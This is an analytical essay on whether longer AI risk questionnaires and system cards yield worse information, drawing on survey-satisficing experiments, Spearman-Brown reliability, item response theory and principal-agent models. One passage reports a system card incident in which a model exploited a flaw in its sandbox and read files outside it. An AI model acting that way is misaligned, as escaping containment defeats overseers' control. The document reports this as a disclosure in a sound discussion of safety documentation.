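# Do longer AI risk questionnaires produce worse information about the system?

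## The forms, the people who answer them and the meaning of worse information

An AI risk questionnaire is a list of questions about an AI system whose answers help somebody decide whether to build, buy, use or permit it. Developers answer such questions about their own models, companies send them to suppliers before signing a contract, and some governments require their own departments to complete them. The finished document may be a form with boxes and scores, or a report with largely fixed headings. Many of these documents have grown so long that people may answer hundreds of questions carelessly, and readers may miss the page that matters among hundreds.

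No known study has tested this directly by randomly giving developers a long or short AI risk questionnaire and then checking their answers against the systems. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on ordinary surveys, studies of auditors, counts of what real AI documents contain, and experiments on readers. How far each finding applies here depends on whether it concerns answering the questionnaire, checking the answers or using the finished document. An *item* is one question, field or checklist line that calls for an answer. The *respondent* is the person, team or software that supplies the answers. The *assessor*, such as an auditor or a buyer's reviewer, checks or scores them. The *reader* uses the finished document to decide something about the system. One person can hold two of these roles, and a published document may reach its readers without an outside assessor.

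### Current forms and their sizes

The model card started out short. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a record of one to two pages with each trained model. The record had nine headings, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations, and six of the headings had a total of 22 prompts. The core of the proposal was test results broken down by group, because commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women and nobody outside the companies could have known beforehand. Later academic templates stayed about as compact. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting datasets, models and systems and found an average of seven topics per template, though at least one dataset form had 31.

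System cards have grown long. A system card is a developer's report on the testing and safeguards of a released AI system, and it covers more than a model card does. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta's argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, has 212 numbered pages. Four of them are a summary, about forty report what the model can do, and the last three mostly list websites that Anthropic blocked during a single benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 was even longer, at 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on preparedness, the company's assessment of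 severe risks, begins on page 71. Page counts may soon mean less, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as a set of linked web pages with an accompanying PDF.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire in the strict sense. Federal departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. An older edition had 51 and 34, so the form has grown by about a quarter, from 85 questions to 106.

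The longest question list here comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) took 382 questions from five existing frameworks, merged those on similar topics to reach 293, and ended with 245 after trials and revisions. The revisions also added 10 questions to match the EU's AI Act and 22 to match an international standard for AI management. Accountability now has 57 questions, while contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, has four. Lee and colleagues attribute the size of the accountability section to the new laws and standards. This is a sensible way to build a compliance tool, but it ties the number of questions on a subject to how much regulators have written about it, and nobody in the process checked which questions separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

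Vendor questionnaires, which a buyer sends to a supplier, are the same kind of form. So is a set of 42 questions drawn from the Australian question bank for investors who want to judge a company's use of AI from outside.

### One answer on its way to a decision

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in the employment insurance programme run to 20 pages. In one item, the department must describe how it will keep the system confined to the client needs it has named. The department begins with the importance of strict adherence to Treasury Board guidelines and the approval process that the rules require. It then adds that agents manually check a random sample of claims in which the model expects no change. Only these checks tell a reader something about this particular system, because the opening would fit any system under the same directive.

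Survey researchers describe answers like that opening as *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that will pass instead of working out the best one. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the other 105 items were to blame, because the same official might have written the same sentences on a one-question form.

The other familiar failure is *item nonresponse*, which means leaving a question blank, or answering "don't know" or "not applicable", without good reason. On Canada's form, an unknown answer still receives a score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. Every answer carries points, up to a total of 169 for the risk questions and 77 for the mitigation questions. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. The resulting percentage sets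 an impact level from I to IV, which determines how much peer review and human involvement the system needs.

A single unknown answer can move a system to a lower impact level. Suppose a system scores 88 of 169 on risk, or 52%, and gets no deduction, which puts it in Level III, high impact. If the team does not know the answer to one question that would have added four points, and picks a zero-point option as instructed, the score drops to 84, or just under 50%, and the system lands in Level II, with lighter duties. On the mitigation questions, the same rule works against the department, because the lowest option earns no credit. So when a team knows little about its system's risks, the system looks safer than it should, and a later reader may have no way to tell a real "no" from a question the team never looked into. If longer questionnaires produce more unknowns, this scoring rule will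 lower the risk scores.

False answers are harder to spot. Many items are *status questions*, which respondents can answer with a bare assertion ("Do you test for bias?"). An *evidence question* requires something checkable, such as a dated test result. Canadian departments need to have documents ready only "upon request". Lee and colleagues concede that their own question bank relies mostly on yes/no questions and risks a "checkbox mentality". They added metrics to the version for investors, pairing the question of whether a company has a process for reporting serious AI incidents to outsiders with the number of incidents it has reported. This is better, but a low number could mean few incidents or poor reporting, and an investor still has to find out which.

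An assessor with 106 answers, or 245, has to choose which to check and may miss a false one. Canada's online tool calculates the score automatically. Departments must consult their lawyers, and privacy officials should review the assessment before it goes online, but each considers the form only from their own specialty.

The document's readers are often not the people its designers had in mind. Arnold and colleagues found that developers made up 61% of the intended audiences of the templates they reviewed, and end users 11%. Even devoted readers skip parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major system cards as they appear, explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that after so many of them he concentrates on what is new. That is reasonable, unless the important change is in a section that looks the same as last time. Readers may also notice the telling fact but give it less weight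 because irrelevant facts surround it, which is known as the *dilution effect*.

A good summary can protect against some of this. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic reports the incident both on page 96 and in the four-page summary, so a reader who stops at page 5 and skips the other 200 pages still learns about it.

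### Three claims about worse information

People who complain that long forms produce worse information may mean that the answers are, on average, less accurate, less complete and more often copied from elsewhere. They may mean that someone who read every answer carefully would learn less about the system than from a shorter form. Or they may mean that the decisions get worse, so that reviewers approve more unsafe systems or reject more safe ones. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

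An invented example shows how they differ. A hospital group is considering 100 AI systems. Ten leak patient data, ten others give wrong results for one group of patients, and the remaining 80 are fine. The short form has one item, on leaks. Suppliers whose systems leak admit it nine times out of ten, no supplier reports a flaw that isn't there, and the hospital group rejects every system with an admitted flaw. It therefore rejects nine of the 20 unsafe systems.

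The hospital then adds an item on patient groups. The extra work makes suppliers less careful, and they admit a flaw only eight times out of ten on either item. The average answer is worse, but suppliers now reveal eight leaking systems and eight that fail a patient group, so the hospital rejects 16. Two further variants show how the result can reverse.

| Form | Flaws admitted, where an item covers them | Unsafe systems exposed (of 20) | Unsafe systems rejected |
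|---|---|---|---|
| One item, on leaks | 9 in 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Two items, on leaks and on patient groups | 8 in 10 | 16 | 16 |
| The same two items, but the hospital overlooks half the admissions | 8 in 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Two items, both on leaks, and suppliers repeat their answer | 8 in 10 | 8 | 8 |

When the hospital overlooks half the admissions in the longer form, it makes a worse decision than it would with the short one, even though the longer form is more informative. When both items concern leaks, all three complaints are justified.

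Suppose a form has *k* items, each about a different flaw found in *n* systems, and suppliers admit a share *p*(*k*) of the flaws on a form of that length. The form then exposes *k* × *n* × *p*(*k*) unsafe systems. This total shrinks as the form gets longer only if *p*(*k*) falls faster than 1/*k*. In the hospital's case, the second item would do net harm only if it cut admissions from 90% to below 45%, which seems unlikely for one extra question.

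The example favors long forms by making two unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that all the flaws are equally common, whereas the two-hundredth item on a real form probably covers a much rarer flaw than the first. It also assumes that there are no false alarms. If each item wrongly flagged just 1% of safe systems, independently of the others, a 200-item form would produce at least one false alarm for about 87% of them. A hospital that rejected every flagged system would then buy almost nothing, and one that learned to ignore single flags would ignore some that were correct.

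### Length and what comes with it

When a form gets longer, it usually also gets harder, more repetitive, less relevant or more laborious, and any of these could make the answers worse even if the number of items stayed the same. The Canadian assessment begins with fields that take seconds, such as the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister. Later, the department has to assess effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, which could take weeks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists ten kinds of information to collect before starting and recommends a team from several disciplines. Much of the work is gathering this information, so cutting the quick fields would shorten the form but barely reduce the work.

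People can easily mistake irrelevant questions for too many questions. When Lee and colleagues tried their question bank on eight research projects, participants said that there sometimes seemed to be too many questions and that not all of them applied at every stage. Teams at an early stage, for example, could say little about a model's accuracy. The researchers then matched questions to stages of development. The complaint probably doesn't reflect fatigue from answering, because no team faced the whole bank. The researchers picked three to five questions for each of eight principles, or 24 to 40 in total, for a first interview of an hour and a half, and came back months later for detail.

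Different forms repeat some of the same questions. Merging similar questions cut the Australian list from 382 to 293, which suggests that a company answering all five source frameworks separately would answer many similar questions more than once. More detailed questions are also not always harder to answer. One of the bank's top-level questions asks whether all users can understand the system's outcome, while a third-level question asks whether the team tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. The detailed question is easier to answer honestly, because the team knows what it tried but nobody can vouch for *all* users. Shortening the form by keeping only the top-level questions may therefore make the answers vaguer.

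A clean test of length would keep an item and the work done to answer it the same, and change only how many other items the respondent has to answer. Most complaints about long AI forms come from settings where all of these changed at once.

### The case for long forms

The best argument for a long form is that people can't report a hazard they haven't thought of, and an item can bring it to mind. In the Australian trial, a project lead working on AI for drug discovery had not considered, until asked, who would own chemical formulas held in university repositories under agreements with third parties. A form with only the ten most common hazards would probably have left that question out. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the risk was a legal one, the people reporting the success had built the tool, and they had no comparison group with a shorter list. The question also came up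 in an interview where the interviewer chose which items to ask from a long list. The long list helped there, but each respondent could still be given a short form.

Whether an extra item helps also depends on how rare and how harmful the flaw is. If only one system in 100 in the hospital example failed a patient group, instead of ten, the short form would still expose nine unsafe systems, now out of 11, while the long form would expose 8.8 on average. The extra item would then slightly reduce the number of unsafe systems found. But if the rare flaw did ten times the harm of a leak, the long form would avert 16 units of harm and the short form nine. The argument for adding items on rare hazards therefore holds only when those hazards are grave.

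Forms are also meant to help people compare systems. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people choosing between models to be able to read the cards side by side, which requires every card to cover the same items, including some that matter little for a particular model. Tailoring a form to each system makes it shorter but makes the systems harder to compare. Longer documents do not solve this by themselves. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that system cards lack a standard structure, which they expect to confuse organisations trying to compare products. Two 200-page system cards with different headings may be harder to compare than a pair of two-page model cards.

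Long documents also serve as a record. If a system later causes harm, investigators will want to know what the developer had tested and claimed, and a dated answer is hard to take back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that many things have to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong", and that he did his best to skip them. Including them and skipping them both make sense. A record can be useful years later even if almost nobody reads it on release day, provided the answers were true when the developer wrote them. Someone deciding this week whether to deploy the system needs far fewer answers, and needs to be able to find them.

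## What measurement theory predicts about adding questions

A long-standing result in psychology is that longer tests give more reliable scores. William Brown and Charles Spearman each published a formula for this effect in the same journal in 1910, Brown's in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*. Any single answer reflects both real differences between systems and chance error, which might arise because the respondent misread a word or asked the wrong colleague. When several questions cover the same thing, the chance errors partly cancel out while the real differences add up.

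### The Spearman-Brown formula, with and without fatigue

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences and not chance error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a whole test:

*rₖ* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one item, *k* is the number of items, and *rₖ* is the reliability of the total score on all *k* items. If *r* is 0.20, a single answer is mostly noise, but the total score has a reliability of 0.83 with 20 such items and 0.95 with 80. The gain from each added item shrinks quickly but never becomes negative.

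If fatigue from the longer form lowers the reliability of every item from 0.20 to 0.05, the 80-item form has a total reliability of 0.81, slightly less than that of 20 items at 0.20. The two forms break even when single-item reliability on the longer one is about 0.059, so fatigue has to remove more than two thirds of each item's reliability before the 80-item form does worse.

Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer. A score's signal-to-noise ratio is its reliable share divided by its unreliable share. For one item it is *r* / (1 − *r*), and for the whole form it is *k* times that. An item with a reliability of 0.20 has a ratio of 0.25, so 20 such items have a ratio of 5. Eighty items answered by tired respondents have a ratio of about 4.2. The total falls only when the ratio per item falls faster than the number of items grows, the same condition that applied to the number of admitted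 flaws in the hospital example.

These figures are illustrative, since no known study has measured *r* for the items of an AI risk questionnaire. The example also assumes that a long form makes every answer worse, including the first. That might happen if a team has to divide a fixed number of hours among all the questions. If people instead start carefully and tire later, the calculation changes.

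| Form | Reliability of one item | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, all careful | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 80 items, all careful | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 80 items, all tired | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 80 items, the first 20 careful and the last 60 pure chance | 0.20, then 0 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the first 20 answers are unchanged, and an assessor who discarded the other 60 would still get a reliability of 0.83. Reliability falls because the total counts all 80 answers as equally good, which is roughly what a form with fixed points per answer does. The late items need to be only slightly better than chance to prevent this. If each has a reliability of about 0.03, the plain total is as reliable as the short form's.

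### Where the formula breaks down

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman-Brown formula for *parallel* items, which measure the same thing equally well, but real items are rarely parallel. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proved that if items are drawn at random from a large pool, the formula holds approximately for long tests even when the items measure many different things, provided that the chance errors are independent of one another. For short tests, Ellis ran simulations, drawing a thousand random forms from each pool and lengthening them to 50 items. When all the items measured one trait, predictions of average reliability from one length to another were off by 0.02 at most. When they measured five unrelated traits, the worst errors were between 0.03 and 0.12, and predictions of the effect of lengthening a short test would easily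 have been too optimistic.

That result is fairly reassuring about the formula but much less so about AI questionnaires, because a long mixed test reliably measures only the average over its pool of items. A hospital cares much less about a supplier's average across data leaks, biased results and staff training than about whether this particular system leaks data. If 80 items cover 80 unrelated hazards, each hazard still has one noisy answer with a reliability of 0.20, and the other 79 answers don't improve it. The pool also isn't a random sample. In the Australian question bank, a simple total would count accountability about fourteen times as heavily as contestability.

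A questionnaire's total score can be reliable even when its most important item is answered carelessly. Suppose that item asks whether an AI agent can make payments without a person's approval, and it is number 74 of 80. A careless answer there changes the total by about one eightieth. The form's reliability could be 0.95 and the buyer still wouldn't know whether the agent can make such payments.

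The more serious problem is that errors may all lean the same way. A vendor that wants to look safe will exaggerate in many of its answers, and adding questions does not average this out. Suppose 10% of the variation between vendors on a single item comes from how safe their systems are, 10% from how much they exaggerate, and 80% from chance. Each vendor exaggerates equally on every item, so exaggeration adds up exactly as real safety does. The reliability still appears to be 0.20 for a single item and 0.95 for the 80-item total, as before. But only 48% of the variation in that total reflects safety, up from 42% with 20 items, and adding more items can never raise it above 50%. This assumes that makers of safe and unsafe systems exaggerate equally. If the makers of unsafe systems exaggerate more, the total reflects safety even less. If every vendor exaggerates by the same amount, the ranking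 is unaffected, but all the scores are too high, which matters wherever a decision depends on a threshold.

Careless answering can mislead in the same direction. Suppose each supplier chooses one box and repeats it all the way down, some ticking "fully in place" and others "partly in place". Reliability estimated from the agreement among each supplier's answers will be 1, although nobody read the questions. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned students and paid respondents to survey formats of differing difficulty, and its title states the result. The fatigue calculation above treated tired answers as noisier. If they are instead more alike, measured reliability rises as the information falls, and an organisation that checks its long form by calculating reliability may take repeated answers for a good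 sign.

### Questions that everyone answers the same way

Spearman-Brown gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, which test designers began developing in the 1950s, describes each item separately. In its common two-parameter version, the probability *P* that a system gets the safe answer on an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for how safe the system is, on a scale fitted to the data. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the level of safety at which half of systems would get the safe answer. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that share rises around *b*. The amount that the item contributes to locating a system on the scale, its *information*, is

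*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

If everyone answers "yes" to a question, *P* is 1 and the question provides no information, whatever it is about. If 99% would answer "yes", *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Information adds up across questions, so four evenly split questions measure a system as precisely as about a hundred questions with 99% agreement, provided they all discriminate equally well. Nearly all companies that sell to governments would probably now answer "yes" to "Does your organisation have a policy on responsible AI?"

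Wording a question more sharply does little to help if the question is too easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an item's difficulty is far from the level of the model under test, higher discrimination adds only a little information. The same item can therefore be useful in one group and useless in another, a point that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes about its own test problems. For example, asking for a named security contact may help a buyer distinguish between small start-ups but not between large vendors.

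Information in this sense is an incomplete guide for safety work because it doesn't account for how bad a rare answer is. It measures how well an item places systems along a scale, averaged over the answers a system might give. If one vendor in a hundred truthfully admits that its system stores patient records unencrypted, that item has almost no information by the formula, but it was still well worth asking. The argument against near-unanimous items is much stronger where unsafe vendors would also say "yes", as they easily can on a status question.

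*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to six safety benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts for language models. One of them, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 prompts, and the researchers had results on it for 82 models. They fitted the item parameters on most of the models and held out ten. For each held-out model, an algorithm picked the next prompt based on the model's responses so far. Six prompts picked this way ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Six random prompts gave a correlation of 0.73.

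So most of that benchmark is redundant for ranking. It is less clear whether selecting prompts by algorithm is worth the trouble. On AIR-Bench, random selection had nearly caught up with the algorithm at 38 prompts. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it did about as well from the start. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, about 556 random questions reached a correlation of 0.90, while the algorithm was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harm and still follow instructions hidden in a document.

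Estimates of how much information each item provides can also be unreliable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared the usual method, which treats each item's difficulty as exactly known, with one that allows for uncertainty about it. The usual method estimated that a large share of benchmark items provided almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Averaging over the uncertainty avoided much of this collapse. For fairly strong models, the two methods' item rankings were negatively correlated (−0.40). A designer who deletes seemingly uninformative items based on one fitted statistical model could therefore delete the wrong ones.

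The benchmark results support the view that a long list of items can contain far less information than its length suggests, but they don't show that a long form makes answers worse. Unlike a questionnaire, which contains a vendor's description of a system, a benchmark records the model's behavior, and fatigue doesn't affect a model's answers at prompt 4,000. Showing even that a list is redundant first requires data from many systems on the full list, which buyers of AI systems seldom have.

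### Why respondents settle for an answer that will pass

The fatigue example assumed that answer quality falls. The usual explanation is the theory of satisficing. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) traces the concept to the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced it in 1956. Jon Krosnick had been applying it to surveys since at least 1987, and set out his account in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). To answer well, a respondent has to find the relevant information and combine it into a judgment. Krosnick proposed that when this takes a lot of effort, some people do it incompletely or with a bias, and others skip it altogether. They take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give every item in a list the same rating.

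The theory predicts more satisficing when the question is hard, and less when the respondent is able and motivated to answer well. Length is not a separate factor, so it has to act through these three, most plausibly by reducing motivation as the form goes on. There is therefore no general number of questions at which answers go bad. An expert who wants to help might answer eighty easy questions well, while a sales assistant who has to reply by Friday might start satisficing at the fifth hard one.

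The evidence for the separate factors is uneven. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), an early test using the 1980 General Social Survey of American opinion, found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, as the theory predicts, but not among people for whom the topic mattered less. More recently, *Personality and survey satisficing* (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith) treated personality as part of motivation and found that it had large effects on choosing the midpoint, repeating one rating and answering "don't know". This supports a role for motivation, but a form's designer can do little about respondents' personalities.

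Krosnick had in mind members of the public with nothing riding on their answers. A vendor may be strongly motivated, but to pass rather than to inform. Ability here depends less on how clever the respondent is than on whether they can find out what the engineers know, and nobody knows everything on a form that runs from encryption to employment law. A survey interviewer accepts almost any answer, so the respondent decides what is good enough, but on a risk questionnaire the assessor also has a say. If the assessor accepts "we follow industry best practice", vendors will write that. A question that asks for evidence raises the minimum, because a dated test result is the least that will pass.

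### Effort moves to what the form measures

Satisficing theory covers only the task of answering, but a team that fills in a form also has other work, some of which may matter more for safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a *principal* who wants an *agent* to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its running example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills on the test. The paper also cites a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers.

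Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a building contractor who divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which she can't. He will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and he is happy to spend them on whatever she prefers because he finds both tasks equally tiring. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he will spend all his time on the schedule, because care over details earns him nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a house built without care is worth nothing to her. Her best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even though she could measure punctuality and values it.

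A vendor filling out a risk questionnaire is in the same position as the contractor. The buyer sees the completed form, and the sale depends on it. Looking for flaws that no item mentions earns the vendor nothing, so the vendor spends its time on the answers. If most of the dangerous flaws are ones the form doesn't mention, the buyer would do better to let less depend on the score. Canada explicitly ties a reward to the score by giving a deduction to departments that earn enough mitigation points. This makes sense if the points correspond to the safeguards that matter and departments have those safeguards in place. Otherwise, the deduction only rewards departments for their answers on the form.

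The conclusion is extreme because the assumptions are. Vendors have reasons to look for unlisted flaws that have nothing to do with the form, since a serious incident can cost them customers and lawsuits. And the two kinds of work need not compete. For a task that the principal can measure without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward comes down to

reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

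where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more of the measured and the unmeasured work is worth to the principal, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Say the unmeasured work is worth three times as much, so *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 3. If the vendor drops half an hour of it for every extra hour on the form, the best reward comes out at −0.5, which in practice means offering none. But if an hour spent on the form *adds* half an hour's worth of other safety work, *d* is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 2.5.

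The effect of extra questions therefore depends heavily on what vendors have to do to answer them. Vendors may find other faults if they have to run a test, but writing about their commitment to testing uncovers no faults and leaves less time to test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also favour giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. For questionnaires, that would mean having a compliance team fill in the forms while engineers look for problems. But this creates the problem Krosnick describes, because the compliance team is then answering questions about a system it didn't build. I don't see a way for a long form to avoid both problems, though a short one with a few questions for the engineers might come close.

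### Predictions that later evidence can test

- The same item should get worse answers in a longer form, and the loss should be larger for hard items and for respondents who lack the knowledge or the will to answer. If only late items suffer, reordering the form would protect the vital ones almost as well as cutting it.
- A modest loss of quality per item isn't enough to justify a shorter form. When a form doubles in length, the signal-to-noise ratio of each item has to fall by more than half before the total gets worse, and this holds only for items that measure the same thing. Where each hazard has its own item, any loss of quality makes the form worse on the hazards it already covered, and the buyer has to weigh that against the new ones.
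- Answers to long forms may look more consistent as they get less accurate. A study that reports only reliability can't settle the matter, and one that compares the answers with the system can.
- If vendors shade their answers, more status questions should barely improve forecasts of incidents or failed tests. Evidence questions should improve them more. A long form of pure assertions that forecast incidents well would count against this.
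- Developers should fill in the parts of a document that somebody checks or rewards, and neglect the rest. If completeness turned out to have nothing to do with checking or reward, the multitask argument would lose most of its force here.

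## Randomised experiments on survey length

If satisficing theory is right, the same question should get a worse answer in a longer questionnaire. Survey researchers can test this by randomly assigning people a long or a short questionnaire, or by putting the same questions early in some copies and late in others. For a long time, few did. *The Effect of Questionnaire Length on Response Rates*, Bogen's 1996 review for the US Census Bureau, quotes a 1973 complaint that people believed in short questionnaires "in spite of little empirical evidence to support it".

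Better experiments have appeared since then, and they disagree. Nearly all of them used members of the public.

### Getting people to answer at all

Longer questionnaires put some people off replying. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a Cochrane review, pooled 72 trials of postal questionnaires with 84,954 participants and found that the odds of a reply were 1.58 times as high for the shorter form. If 30% of people would return the long form, about 40% would return the short one, although results varied widely between trials. The announced length also affects how many people start. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, invited people in Croatia to take a web survey. When the stated length was 10 minutes, 75% started it, compared with 65% at 20 minutes and 62% at 30.

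A vendor that wants a contract has to return the buyer's questionnaire, so these figures provide little direct evidence about AI forms. They do make the experiments on quality harder to interpret, because if careless people are the ones who discard long forms, the answers that come back will look better than they should.

### Experiments in which later answers got worse

Galesic and Bosnjak also varied where questions came in the survey. When questions came later, people answered them faster, wrote less in the open boxes and gave more uniform ratings. This suggests that people were making less effort, but it doesn't prove that their answers were wrong. Someone who has used the same rating scale forty times may answer quickly because they know it.

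Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) came closer to measuring accuracy in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*. In an 18-minute web survey, 363 people reached six questions on diet and exercise after about 2.7 minutes, and 369 others reached the same questions after about 10.2 minutes. Respondents rated each behaviour from 1 ("much less than I should") to 7 ("much more than I should"). The average rating for eating vegetables was 4.63 when the question came early and 3.92 when it came late. The average for fruit fell from 4.20 to 3.46, the three exercise averages fell by a little under 0.3 each, and the average for sweets stayed about the same.

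The late answers also predicted body mass index less well. All respondents gave their height and weight near the end. The six early answers together explained 25% of the variation in body mass index, compared with 17% for the six late answers. People who eat more vegetables than they think they should tend not to report eating too many sweets. That correlation weakened from −0.29 to −0.15, which would be expected if some people had stopped noticing which food the question was about.

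That is a big loss for seven and a half minutes, and tiredness may not explain all of it. Random ticking would pull the averages towards the midpoint of 4, but the average for fruit moved further from it. A habit of ticking low numbers would have lowered the rating for sweets as well. The late group had also just answered a different set of questions, which may have changed how they judged their own habits. Those questions are a less likely explanation for the weaker link with body mass index, so that result is better evidence of fatigue.

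Sahlqvist, Song and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of questionnaire length, personalisation and reminder type on response rate*, posted a questionnaire on travel and exercise to 1,000 people in Cambridge and Southampton. Half got a 24-page version and half got a 15-page version. Only 171 people replied, and they left 9.8% of the items blank on the long form and 5.8% on the short one. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, point out that this comparison is confounded because the short form left out some kinds of question, possibly the ones that people tend to skip.

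The results by section support this objection. In the final section, where people with the long form should have been most tired, they skipped 6.0% of the items, compared with 9.6% for people with the short form. The largest gap, 12.9% for the long form against 4.9% for the short, was in the second of the seven sections, before most people would have tired. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the 24-page form as a whole produced more blanks, but poor evidence that its length was the reason.

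The largest losses come from household interviews in Liberia and Malawi that lasted about two and a half hours. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) randomised the order of three blocks of questions, so that the section on assets, for example, began after about 77 minutes in one version and 106 in another. On questions with no set list of answers, such as how many gifts of money the household had made, each extra hour of interviewing cut the number of things people reported by between 26% and 64%. The losses were smaller when the interviewer read out a fixed list, such as the one of about 35 food items, but an extra hour still made people 10% to 19% more likely to report nothing for a given item. Total reported spending on food fell by 25%.

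These hourly figures extrapolate somewhat from the data, since the random order moved questions by half an hour at most. A delay of that size would cut reported food spending by perhaps an eighth. Jeong and colleagues also caution that they didn't randomise the style of question, so the topics with fixed lists may have been easier. Still, answers to an item that names a hazard may suffer much less from coming late in a risk form than answers to a closing request to "describe any other risks".

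Most of the other interview experiments that Jeong and colleagues summarise found similar results. In Ethiopia, asking about diet 15 minutes later in a phone survey reduced the reported variety of foods by 8% to 17%. In another study, the number of work activities reported for a household member fell by 2% with each step down the list of members. But an experiment with farmers in western Kenya found no effect of time. IFPRI, a research institute on food policy, warns that similar losses could affect any questions that an interviewer repeats for each item on a long list, such as purchases or plots of land. Many risk questionnaires also repeat the same three or four questions for each safeguard.

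### Experiments in which length did little harm

The experiment by Hanson and colleagues used far longer forms than most. In 2021 they invited 4,000 Austrian households to complete the European Social Survey on the web or on paper. Half got the full 274-question version and half got a 182-question version. The invitations gave expected times of 50 and 35 minutes, and people took about ten minutes longer on average. The response rate was 34% for the long form and 38% for the short one.

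Answer quality barely differed between the long and short forms. Of the 121 questions in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.38 in the long form and 3.20 in the short one. People with the long form had up to 92 extra questions before they reached the 21 on personal values in the final section, but their ratings there were about as varied as those of people with the short form. Two questions about gay men and lesbians that should get opposite answers got them at least as consistently in the long form. Using paper or the web made more difference than length. People on paper skipped over twice as many questions as those on the web, although people chose between the two themselves.

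A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out some harm. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 fewer skipped questions in the long form to about 1.1 more. An extra 1.1 would be an increase of a third, but it would be less than 1% of the 121 questions, and few users of the data would notice it.

A Swedish experiment had much the same result. Sandelin (2022), in *The effects of questionnaire length on response rate, non-response bias*, sent 8,000 residents of Gothenburg either 205 questions on 12 pages or 149 on 9. The response rate was 45.8% for the longer form and 48.5% for the shorter one, and the whole difference came from people who replied on paper. People who replied to the longer form were no more likely to skip questions or give up halfway. The longer form also didn't weaken the relationship between reported household income and how often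 people ate out, how satisfied they were with life or whether they lived with a partner. However, it made the sample less representative, because it reduced replies from people under 30 and those aged 50 to 64, but not from those in between.

Telephone interviews gave a more mixed result. In *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*, Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland to one 60-minute interview, one 45-minute interview, or two 30-minute interviews. Forty-six questions on wellbeing came after 141 other questions in the 60-minute interview, 86 in the 45-minute interview, and 36 in the second 30-minute interview.

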